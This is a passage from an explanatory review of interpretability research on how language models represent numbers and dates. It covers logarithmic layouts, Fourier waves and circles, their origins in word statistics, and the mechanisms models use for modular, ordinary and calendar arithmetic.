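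The logarithms fitted better than the plain differences at all 16 layers in the second half of both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. At Llama's best layers, they explained 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances, against 14 to 32% for the plain differences. A compressed scale also fitted better for durations from a second to a year and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, showed the same pattern for numbers, with a somewhat weaker fit.

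Cacioli's explanation is that global measures and local probes test different things. Comparing all the distances tests whether 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. A probe tests whether the value can be recovered from one activation. This can work on any smooth curve, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. For example, 500 lies 90% of the way along a logarithmic line from 1 to 1,000, but 45 lies 53% of the way along the stretch from 40 to 50, almost in the middle.

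The distinction is sound, but it isn't needed to reconcile AlQuabeh and colleagues with Zhu and colleagues. Cacioli describes the probes of Zhu and colleagues as favouring a linear scale over a logarithmic one, but those probes were trained to predict logarithms. GPT-J is harder to explain because its first component is nearly straight from 0 to 99. That range is wide enough to show a logarithmic bend, since 50 would lie 85% of the way along a logarithmic line from 1 to 99. The model, the layer or the presence of much larger numbers could explain the difference, but no experiment here varied them one at a time.

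Cacioli's results also provide little evidence about circles. Of the study's 17 numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in 0 and so share the same point on a period-10 circle. Cacioli planned to check for repeating patterns if the smooth curves fitted badly, but they fitted well enough that the check never ran. The study is good evidence that compressed size dominates the distances between widely separated numbers, but it doesn't show whether a smaller part of the activation also records the last digit.

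The compressed layout also doesn't show how a model compares numbers. Cacioli asked models which of two quantities was larger, using pairs such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75% of the time when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller, and 89% of the time when it was three times the smaller. Its estimated threshold was a difference of 20%, within the human range of 10 to 25%, but the confidence interval ran from 4 to 36%. Mistral had the same kind of layout, but its answers depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

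When Cacioli moved Llama's activations along a direction for size, the effect was about four times that of random directions at layer 5, but only 1.2 times at layer 23, where the logarithmic layout was clearest. The layers with the clearest layout may therefore not be the ones that compare numbers. This is tentative, since 26 numbers are too few to single out one direction in 4,096 dimensions.

### The mental number line

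AlQuabeh and colleagues took the idea of a compressed line from psychology. Young children and adults with little schooling tend to spread out small numbers and squeeze large ones together when they place them along a line. Schooling makes the spacing more even, but some compression remains when people estimate or deal with large numbers. People are also quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the two are far apart (the symbolic distance effect) and, for a fixed difference, when both are small. A compressed mental number line would explain both effects, because 1 and 2 lie further apart on it than 8 and 9.

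*A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* (Valério, Debray and colleagues, October 2026) extended this work to fractions. Twenty adults in a high-resolution brain scanner saw the whole numbers from 0 to 5 and the fractions 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/2 and 5/2, one at a time, and judged whether each was larger or smaller than the one before. Comparing two fractions took 1,192 milliseconds on average, compared with 808 for two whole numbers. People were slower and less accurate when the values were close, whether the pair was two fractions, two whole numbers or one of each.

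Valério and colleagues then applied PCA to the brain activity for the twelve numbers. The first component separated fractions from whole numbers, and the second ordered all twelve almost perfectly by size. Together they explained 36% of the variance. The size component appeared in only 13 of the 20 people. In part of the parietal cortex, a region near the top and back of the brain, the researchers also found a map of preferred sizes shared by fractions and whole numbers.

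As in language models, size takes up one direction and something else about the number takes up another. The experiment provides little evidence about compression, because the numbers only went up to 5. The difficulty of a comparison did follow the logarithm of the distance between the two numbers, but that doesn't mean the numbers themselves are spaced logarithmically along a line. Valério and colleagues also mention a rival explanation of the distance effect, in which it comes from stronger associations between numbers that often occur together.

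### Similar digits and similar values

In the brain scans described in Live Science's *Brain scans reveal 'number line' that's used to mentally compare values*, brain activity reflected a number's value and not just its digits, according to the cognitive neuroscientist Abiot Derbie. The fraction 1/4, for example, contains the digit 4 but has a value close to 0. Language models separate value from digits less cleanly. They learn from text in which 911 can be a quantity or a telephone number, and they have to tell which from the context.

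*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) tested this by asking six models to judge how similar pairs of numbers are. Two numbers can be similar because they are close in value or because they have a small edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. For example, 799 and 800 are adjacent in value but differ in all three digits, while 133 and 833 are 700 apart but differ in only one. The models' representations mixed the two kinds of similarity. The wrong sums that Levy and Geva collected are consistent with this, since an answer with one wrong digit is close to the right one as a string even when it is off by 200.

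The layout also warps where numbers gain a digit. For example, GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examines this kind of warping.

In Cacioli's data, the number of digits explained 8 to 15% of the variance in the distances, compared with 55 to 63% for the logarithm of the value. Digits also affect how quickly people respond to numbers. Reaction times jump where the tens digit changes, and people compare two-digit numbers faster when the larger number also has the larger last digit.

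### The same numbers in different tasks

The activation for a number depends on whether the number is being used as, for example, a count of apples, the answer to a sum or an example of an odd number. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences for tasks such as counting, comparing, adding, multiplying and naming the next number. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematics, and mostly took activations three quarters of the way through the layers.

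Hu and colleagues found that the arrangement of the numbers barely changed between tasks. They shifted, rotated and rescaled one task's points to match another's as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers.

The directions did change from task to task. In the mathematical Qwen model, the main components of one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another. The overlap was larger for closely related tasks, reaching 36 to 42% for naming the next number and naming the previous one. A researcher who finds a direction for size in one task therefore can't assume it will work in another, even if the plots look identical.

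Hu and colleagues also measured the angle between the direction for size and the direction from even to odd numbers, which was 88.8 degrees. They interpret this as a sign that the model keeps the two properties separate. But the odd numbers from 1 to 9 and the even ones both average 5, so the difference between the two groups would contain almost no size even if the model didn't separate them. The direction for prime numbers was at 68.8 degrees to the direction for size. The primes in this range average 4.25 and the composite numbers 6.75, so some of the departure from 90 degrees also comes from the choice of numbers.

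### The same waves in different models

Model families with different training data and designs have similar number embeddings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Between any two models, the pattern of similarities among number embeddings matched better than the pattern among random tokens, although some Phi models matched less well. The 63 strongest frequencies were also the same in all eight models. The exact figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose 63 as the largest number that gave perfect agreement.

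They then built a probe that assumes this wave structure. It turns an activation into a set of features and learns the frequency, height and starting point of a sine wave over the numbers 0 to 999 for each feature. It predicts the number whose wave values best match the features. The probe was more than 90% accurate in most cases on numbers missing from its training data, tested in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. It was least accurate at the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer also worked well on others, so the layout stays much the same through most of the model.

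Štefánik and colleagues also tested whether a stronger wave pattern reduces arithmetic errors. When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, they mixed its activation with an artificial one that their probe decoded as the right answer. With the best layer and mixing strength, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. This result shows that later layers can turn the wave pattern into an answer. The researchers had to know the right answer first, so the method isn't a way to make a model more reliable.

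In a second experiment, Štefánik and colleagues skipped the layers where the activation moved away from the pattern their probe was designed to read. They did not give the model the correct answer, and its accuracy on multiplication and division improved in four of six cases.

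## Why do these layouts appear?

Models with different designs form similar layouts, so the cause is probably something they share. They all learn from text, and Karkada and colleagues show that counts of how often words occur near each other are enough to produce circles, open curves and ripples. Their proofs cover word embedding models such as word2vec, which are simpler than language models because they learn from these counts alone.

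### From word counts to a circle

Let P(i) be the probability of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j occur close together. If the words were unrelated, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with a matrix M, which has one row and one column for each word:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

An entry of M is 0 when the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. If they appear together twice as often as chance predicts, the entry is 2/3. This is close to log 2 ≈ 0.69 because M approximates the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)), a standard measure of association.

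Some of the same researchers had already shown that word2vec approximately finds vectors whose dot products match these entries, so that w(i) · w(j) ≈ M(i, j). These vectors are built from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector v is a list with one value per word that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d leading eigenvectors, and word i's coordinate along each is √λ · v(i). With enough dimensions, you can find the principal components of a group of words, such as the months, from the months' block of M once you subtract their average.

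The central assumption is that M(i, j) depends only on the interval between two words. January and February should then be as strongly associated as June and July. A small invented example shows why this produces a circle. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
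| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. Using the first list as horizontal coordinates and the second as vertical ones puts the seasons in order around a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). A third eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only 0.3, so it moves the seasons by a smaller amount, alternately above and below the plane of the circle, which bends the circle into a saddle. The last eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), is the same for every season, so subtracting the average removes it.

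The same thing happens for any number of items N in a cycle. Each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted by one place, which mathematicians call a circulant matrix. Write C(d) for the entry at interval d, and multiply the matrix by the wave cos(2πkj/N), where j numbers the items. The result at item j is the sum of C(d) cos(2πk(j + d)/N) over all intervals d. Since C(d) = C(−d), the sine terms cancel, and what remains is

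[Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/N)] × cos(2πkj/N).

This is the original wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on j. The sine wave with the same k is multiplied by the same number, so the two waves form a circle. The coordinates on this circle are the Fourier features introduced earlier, with period T = N/k.

The sizes of the circles depend on how quickly the association fades with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve, exp(−distance/σ), fits the months and years well. If the whole cycle has length 2, and there are many points on it, the variance along each axis of the nth circle is proportional to

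a(n)² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

For σ = 1, the first three values are 0.184, 0.049 and 0.022. The first circle accounts for about 59% of the total variance, the second for 16% and the third for 7%. A plot of two principal components therefore shows a circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples when you add more dimensions. The second wave rises and falls twice a year, which is why the months also move up and down in a third dimension. With a much narrower association, such as σ = 0.1, the values are 0.182, 0.143 and 0.106, so the first circle would hardly dominate.

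### What changes for an open sequence

Years don't form a cycle, so the first and last ones have neighbours on only one side. The principal components are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. For σ = 1, the equations of Karkada and colleagues give first, second and third waves that complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles between the first item and the last, with variances of 0.39, 0.17 and 0.08. No two waves share a frequency, so no pair forms a circle. The first two instead trace an open arc, and later ones add more bends.

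### Tests on word embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues counted how often words from a 25,000-word vocabulary appeared within 16 words of each other in the English Wikipedia. For both months and years, the entries in M depended mostly on the interval between the two dates. They fitted σ to these counts, calculated the expected curves and compared them with word embeddings and with activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The loop of months and the rippled curve of years appeared in both the embeddings and the activations.

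Waves on their own are weak evidence for the theory, since PCA also finds waves in random walks. The fitted curves are stronger evidence because they matched the relative sizes of the waves in the word embeddings. They usually got the overall scale wrong, because the simplest version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, when about half of them are negative. The embedding curve also has kinks at the years of the two world wars, where the text breaks the interval rule because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years.

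The language model also differed from the theory because of how it splits text into tokens. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into single digits, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations. When the researchers gave it the names of US states, the largest component separated names with two tokens, such as New York, from the rest, so they left it out of the comparison. The next components varied slowly across the map, much as a model based on the distances between states predicted.

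### The circle without the months' own counts

The months' circle survives even if no two months ever occur together more often than chance. Karkada and colleagues describe this as removing every sentence that contains two months. In practice, they set all the month-to-month entries of M to zero and built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions from the altered matrix. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the values that the researchers had deleted. (They left "May" out of this analysis because of its other meanings.)

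Other words explain how this is possible. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If many words depend on the time of year, December and January can get similar vectors because they have similar relations to those words. The time of year acts as a latent variable, a quantity that influences the text without being one of the words. In the researchers' model, each word i has a preferred time t(i), and its probability at time t is

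P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − t(i))],

where g is highest at zero. If words occur independently once the time is fixed, averaging over the year gives P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(t(i) − t(j))] for some function K. The interval rule, which was an assumption before, now follows from the model. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves also grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the months' counts changes only 144 entries. With many seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors barely move. The embedding has to leave out the smaller eigenvectors for this to work, because an embedding with all 25,000 dimensions would reproduce the deleted entries as zeros.

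To test this, the researchers built embeddings from just the months and ten seasonal words, again without the month-to-month counts. The months came out in the right order, but not when the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen". The researchers had chosen seasonal words whose embeddings aligned strongly with those of the months, which partly explains the success. But the failure with number words shows that not just any words can put the months in order.

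### When a network has room for every word

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the same circle in a network with a different task. They trained an autoencoder on lists showing which of 10,000 words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. The network compressed each list into a shorter vector and rebuilt the list from it. The vectors for the months formed a circle, and the vector for "Christmas" pointed towards December. The shared direction helps the network rebuild the lists, because a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas.

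The layout depended on how many dimensions the network's vector had. In a simpler experiment with 12 artificial items whose correlations formed a cycle, the items lay on a circle when the vector had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 each item had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. In the Wikipedia network, the months also lost their ordered layout as the number of dimensions increased, and they lost it before the Roman numerals did.

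This limits how far the theory of word embeddings extends. Word2vec is trained to reproduce the associations between words, so extra dimensions let it represent the circle more accurately. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the words themselves, so with enough dimensions it no longer has to place related words together. A language model is trained on a different task, predicting the next token, and the proofs don't show how much its layouts depend on having a limited number of dimensions.

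### Spheres, chords and distances along a curve

Moving every month forward by the same number of steps is a symmetry, because it leaves the months' associations unchanged. Other groups of words have other symmetries. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) proves that such a symmetry determines which waves can appear in the embedding, while the text determines their sizes. The paper tests this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Treating chord pairs as equivalent if transposition or inversion turns one into the other explains 82% of the variance in M. The theory then predicts the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory, and the embeddings match the prediction almost exactly.

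On a sphere, the corresponding waves are called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues looked for them in existing data on how seven language models represent 188 stars and constellations. They found them in the predicted order in five models. The theorems concern word embeddings, so applying them to the models' activations is an extrapolation. A weaker version of the sphere appeared in embeddings built from four astronomy books, but the researchers had picked those books from 24 because their word counts tracked positions in the sky.

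Modell and colleagues start from the concept instead of the text. They define a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates around a year. If each value corresponds to its own direction in the activations, and this mapping is continuous both ways, the layout must have the same topology as the concept. For example, a cycle becomes a loop, possibly a bent one. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions (how closely they align) depends only on the distance between the values. They then prove that lengths along the layout equal lengths in the concept, up to a constant factor, though straight-line distances across a bend need not match.

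For the 365 dates of the year, distance along the loop in an OpenAI embedding model correlated at 0.97 with distance in the calendar. For the twentieth-century years in GPT-2, ordinary distances between years didn't fit, but Modell and colleagues got a correlation of 0.99 when they used log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the step from 1990 to 1991 is about four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. This is hard to reconcile with a rule in which only the interval matters, although GPT-2 learned from different text than the Wikipedia embeddings. The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, so it needs testing on other models.

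They also explain the ripples differently. A layer can calculate more functions of a value with a single matrix if the values lie on a curve that winds through several dimensions. On this view, the ripples exist because they are useful, whereas in the theory of Karkada and colleagues they would appear even if nothing used them.

### Peaks without separable remainders

A pattern in the embeddings can have little to do with calculation, and numbers are the clearest example. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of numbers up to 999. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings. The same peaks appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in text, which involve no model.

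They then tested whether a linear probe could read the remainder of a number n after division by T, written n mod T, from its embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

κ is 0% at chance and 100% for a perfect probe. To compare designs fairly, the researchers trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. At period 10, κ was 85% for a transformer and 78% for Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design. It was near zero for an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though the LSTM had more power at that period than the transformer.

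Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen with embeddings that have only one coordinate. They put the number n at

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. For T = 10, this adds A times the last digit to B times the number formed by the digits before it. Take A = 1 and the numbers from 0 to 999:

- If B = 0.001, the number 374 lies at 4 + 0.037 = 4.037. All numbers ending in 4 lie between 4 and 4.1, so nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits perfectly.
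- If B = 1, the number 374 lies at 4 + 37 = 41, the same point as 365 and 383. The thousand numbers share 109 points, and a classifier can be right about only one number at each point, so it can't get more than 10.9% right.

The total power at period 10 and its overtones is the same in both cases. It depends only on the distances between the average positions for the ten last digits, and changing B shifts all ten averages equally. Even with B = 1, period 10 has about a hundred times the power of neighbouring periods. A Fourier peak therefore shows that the averages differ, but not that the individual numbers form separate groups. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the groups overlapped.

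Also according to the theorem, no linear probe can beat chance if the power at these periods is zero. This is true of a fitted logistic regression, the kind of probe used in the experiments, but not of every linear probe. For example, if 0, 1, 2 and 3 lie at −1, 0, 1 and 0, there is no power at period 2, yet a probe that labels points above 0.5 as even and the rest as odd gets three of the four right.

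### Where the separable groups come from

Fu and colleagues next changed the training text or limited how much of it a transformer could process at once. The Fourier peaks remained after every change, but the separable groups did not.

| Training condition | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to each other | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible to each other | 53.0 |
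| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No number visible to any other | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | About 0 |

In the last condition, each number kept its overall frequency but lost any connection to its surroundings. The peaks must then come from frequency alone, perhaps because people write round numbers more often. Karkada and colleagues propose a different origin, since their matrix M corrects for how common each word is. The separable groups, however, depend on several kinds of co-occurrence. Numbers still reached 45 when no other numbers appeared in their context, so the surrounding words carry some of the information, and other numbers add more. The language models also extracted more from the original text than word2vec, a standard word embedding, which reached only 29.

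The network's design also mattered. The LSTM's κ at period 10 rose from chance to 39 when the researchers added residual connections, which gave it the equivalent of a transformer's residual stream. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights during training, had a smaller effect. The transformer reached 85.4 with Muon, a recent optimiser, and 72.1 with the widely used AdamW. Mamba-2, another recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW (80.1) than with Muon (76.7).

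Larger models separate these groups almost perfectly. In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was above 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10. For remainders after division by 7, κ stayed near chance in most of the models but reached 84 in DeepSeek-V3, the largest. The models differ in training data as well as size, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

A network can also learn separable groups from arithmetic alone, but this depends on how the model's tokenizer splits numbers into tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition. When the tokenizer split numbers of up to nine digits into blocks of three, κ was nearly perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer fitted into one token, κ stayed near chance, and the Fourier peaks varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights. The researchers argue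 that splitting a number forces the network to calculate remainders, which a network with a token for every possible answer never needs to do. For example, to add 700 and 600 within one block, the network has to output 300, the remainder of 1,300 after division by 1,000, and carry 1.

The number base also mattered. Training in base 10 produced separable remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 produced them for 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network benefits when it can split the base into factors that share no divisor, such as 2 and 5, which isn't possible for 16. They tested only one base that can't be split this way, so this is still a hypothesis.

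### What word statistics leave open

If a layout comes from word statistics, a model can have it without using it to compute anything, which may be why GPT-2 has calendar circles but can't do calendar arithmetic. To see whether the layout has a practical benefit, Fu and colleagues trained two of their models further on addition. The model that had learned from the original text improved much faster than the one that had seen random numbers. However, the second model had also missed everything else it could have learned about numbers from text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the layout.

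Word-pair statistics also can't explain how a layout changes with context. For example, "May" moves onto the circle of months once the prompt makes clear that it means the month. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for such changes.

Other layouts arise because a task requires them, as with the circles in networks trained on modular addition. Prieto and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, such as north-west, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network couldn't learn the map from how often cities occur together. A linear probe could still read the coordinates of cities it hadn't been trained on from their embeddings, with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the part of each embedding that encodes the coordinates, the network's accuracy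 fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only that part, accuracy fell to 22%, about what guessing among four directions would give.

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a layout matches the correlations in the data. If the layout appears without those correlations, the task is more likely to be the cause. This check works for small networks with controlled data but is much harder to apply to a language model. Months follow a cycle in the text, and questions about months require the model to treat them as a cycle, so either cause would produce the same circle.

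## Do language models use the circles to add?

### Adding by rotation

Small transformers trained only on modular addition do add on circles. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, as a clock does with 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and quickly got all of these right. It did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

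The algorithm that the network learned is easier to follow on a circle of twelve months. If December is at 0 degrees, August (8) is at 240 degrees, and moving forward six months is a turn of 180 degrees. The two angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, where February lies. A network works with coordinates instead of angles, so it has to combine them with the angle-addition formulas:

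cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the angle for one step, or 30 degrees. August has the coordinates (−0.5, −0.87) and six has (−1, 0), so the formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the coordinates of February. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

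which is highest when c is the right answer. The first two formulas multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, so they need the attention heads and the MLP. The last step needs only a matrix.

The network used five circles. One step is k/113 of a turn, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, depending on the circle. With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If the five circles count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

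Nanda and colleagues found the products from the angle-addition formulas in the MLP's activations, and the scoring formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved performance. This is much stronger evidence than a circle in the embeddings, because the researchers traced the calculation from the inputs to the answer.

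### A second algorithm on the same circles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use the same circular embeddings in a different way. They call the rotation algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network starts by averaging the two points, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

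For August and six, the midpoint lies at an angle of 210 degrees, which is half of 420. The network then has to double this angle, which it can do with absolute values because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. An MLP that turns negative values into zero can easily compute absolute values, whereas the Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide.

The Pizza's weakness is that the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is zero when the two points are opposite each other. On the circle of months, 10 + 4 should give 2 and 11 + 5 should give 4, but both pairs average to the centre. Pizza networks therefore need several circles, because points opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

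The embeddings look the same in both kinds of network, so the researchers had to study the outputs to tell the networks apart. In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs on each circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock.

Some networks reached full accuracy without circular embeddings. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had them, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. To count as circular, an embedding's first four principal components had to be almost pure waves, so some of the other networks may have had less perfect circles. Even for a cyclic task, a network doesn't need a clean circle, and finding a circle isn't enough to identify the algorithm.

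### Size and remainders in pretrained models

Language models also use waves for ordinary addition, which isn't cyclic. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7% accuracy. In the middle layers, the model's provisional answer was often within 10 of the right one but rarely exact.

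For "Put together 15 and 93", most of the MLPs raised the scores of numbers near 108. The MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. As in GPT-J's helix, waves with long periods give the approximate size, and waves with short periods separate neighbours such as 107 and 108.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing either the long waves or the short ones (those with periods of up to about 10) from the outputs of the MLPs, the attention heads or both. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

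| Removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the explanation. Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without the short waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6.

The waves seem to come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on addition from scratch, it got 54% of the sums right. When they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model and kept these fixed during training, it got 100% right in all five runs. The experiment doesn't show that the waves caused the improvement, because pretrained embeddings also contain other information about numbers.

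The filters show that the model needs both long and short waves, but they don't show that it rotates one number's point by the other's angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark make that stronger claim about GPT-J, arguing that it combines the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. Testing this claim requires looking at the neurons that combine the helices.

### Arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb

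In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons and reached a different conclusion. They argue that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when, for example, the first number is even. It takes the combined effect of many such rules to produce 158.

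About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer of the second half of the model were enough for nearly all of its arithmetic performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. They found similar results in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

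Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers is using a wave with period 2. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 looks like a rule of thumb when studied alone, but it could be one of several neurons that together put the sum at the right place on a circle. The researchers chose the types of rules by looking at the neurons' activity, which they acknowledge may favour patterns people find easy to recognise. The accounts still differ on whether the neurons are a loose collection or parts of an organised calculation.

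### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it represents months on a circle and could instead rotate August by half a turn.

The researchers tested every starting month, weekday and hour with offsets of up to two full cycles. The last two columns separate questions whose answer wraps past the end of the list, such as December or Sunday, from those whose answer doesn't.

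| Task | Offsets up to one cycle | Offsets in the second cycle | No wrapping | Wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.9% | 48.6% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 51.0% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 97.0% | 44.6% | 100% | 60.6% |

On plain sums of two numbers up to 100, the model was 97.2% accurate. If it added months by rotating around a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing June. Longer offsets pass December more often, which could explain part of the difference in accuracy. But even with offsets of up to twelve months, the figures imply that the model correctly answered all 66 questions that didn't pass December and only 52 of the 78 that did.

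### Where the model combines month and offset

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the place where the model combines the month with the offset. They used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that learns which directions to replace. If h₁ is the activation for one prompt and h₂ the activation for another, the patched activation is

h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁),

where the columns of R are the learned directions, between 8 and 16 of them in a space of 4,096. For example, replacing only the starting month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October" should change the answer to December.

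At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18 of 32, replacing the starting item or the offset gave the expected answer in 93 to 99% of test cases for months, weekdays and hours. After that MLP, replacing the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but replacing the answer itself now worked in 85% of cases for months, 94% for hours, 98% for weekdays and 97% for plain addition. The researchers trained the directions separately for each task, so this agreement suggests a shared mechanism.

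The month circle was present at the month's own token in many layers. However, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its inputs. This is weaker evidence than the patching, because they searched only the five largest principal components and could have missed a smaller circle.

### Exchanging months and numbers

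If the model computes 14 on the way to February, activations should be interchangeable between month questions and ordinary sums. Feucht and colleagues took the activation for "6 + 8 =" and patched the relevant directions into an unrelated month question, which should make the model answer February. At layer 18, such patches produced the predicted answer in at least 40% of cases for each of the three calendar tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right.

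Feucht and colleagues then patched in the other direction, from month questions into sums. With the activation from "six months after August", the model should answer 14. The patched model gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting cases where it answered 114 instead of 14, and never produced a month. They suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified in month questions because those questions never require one.

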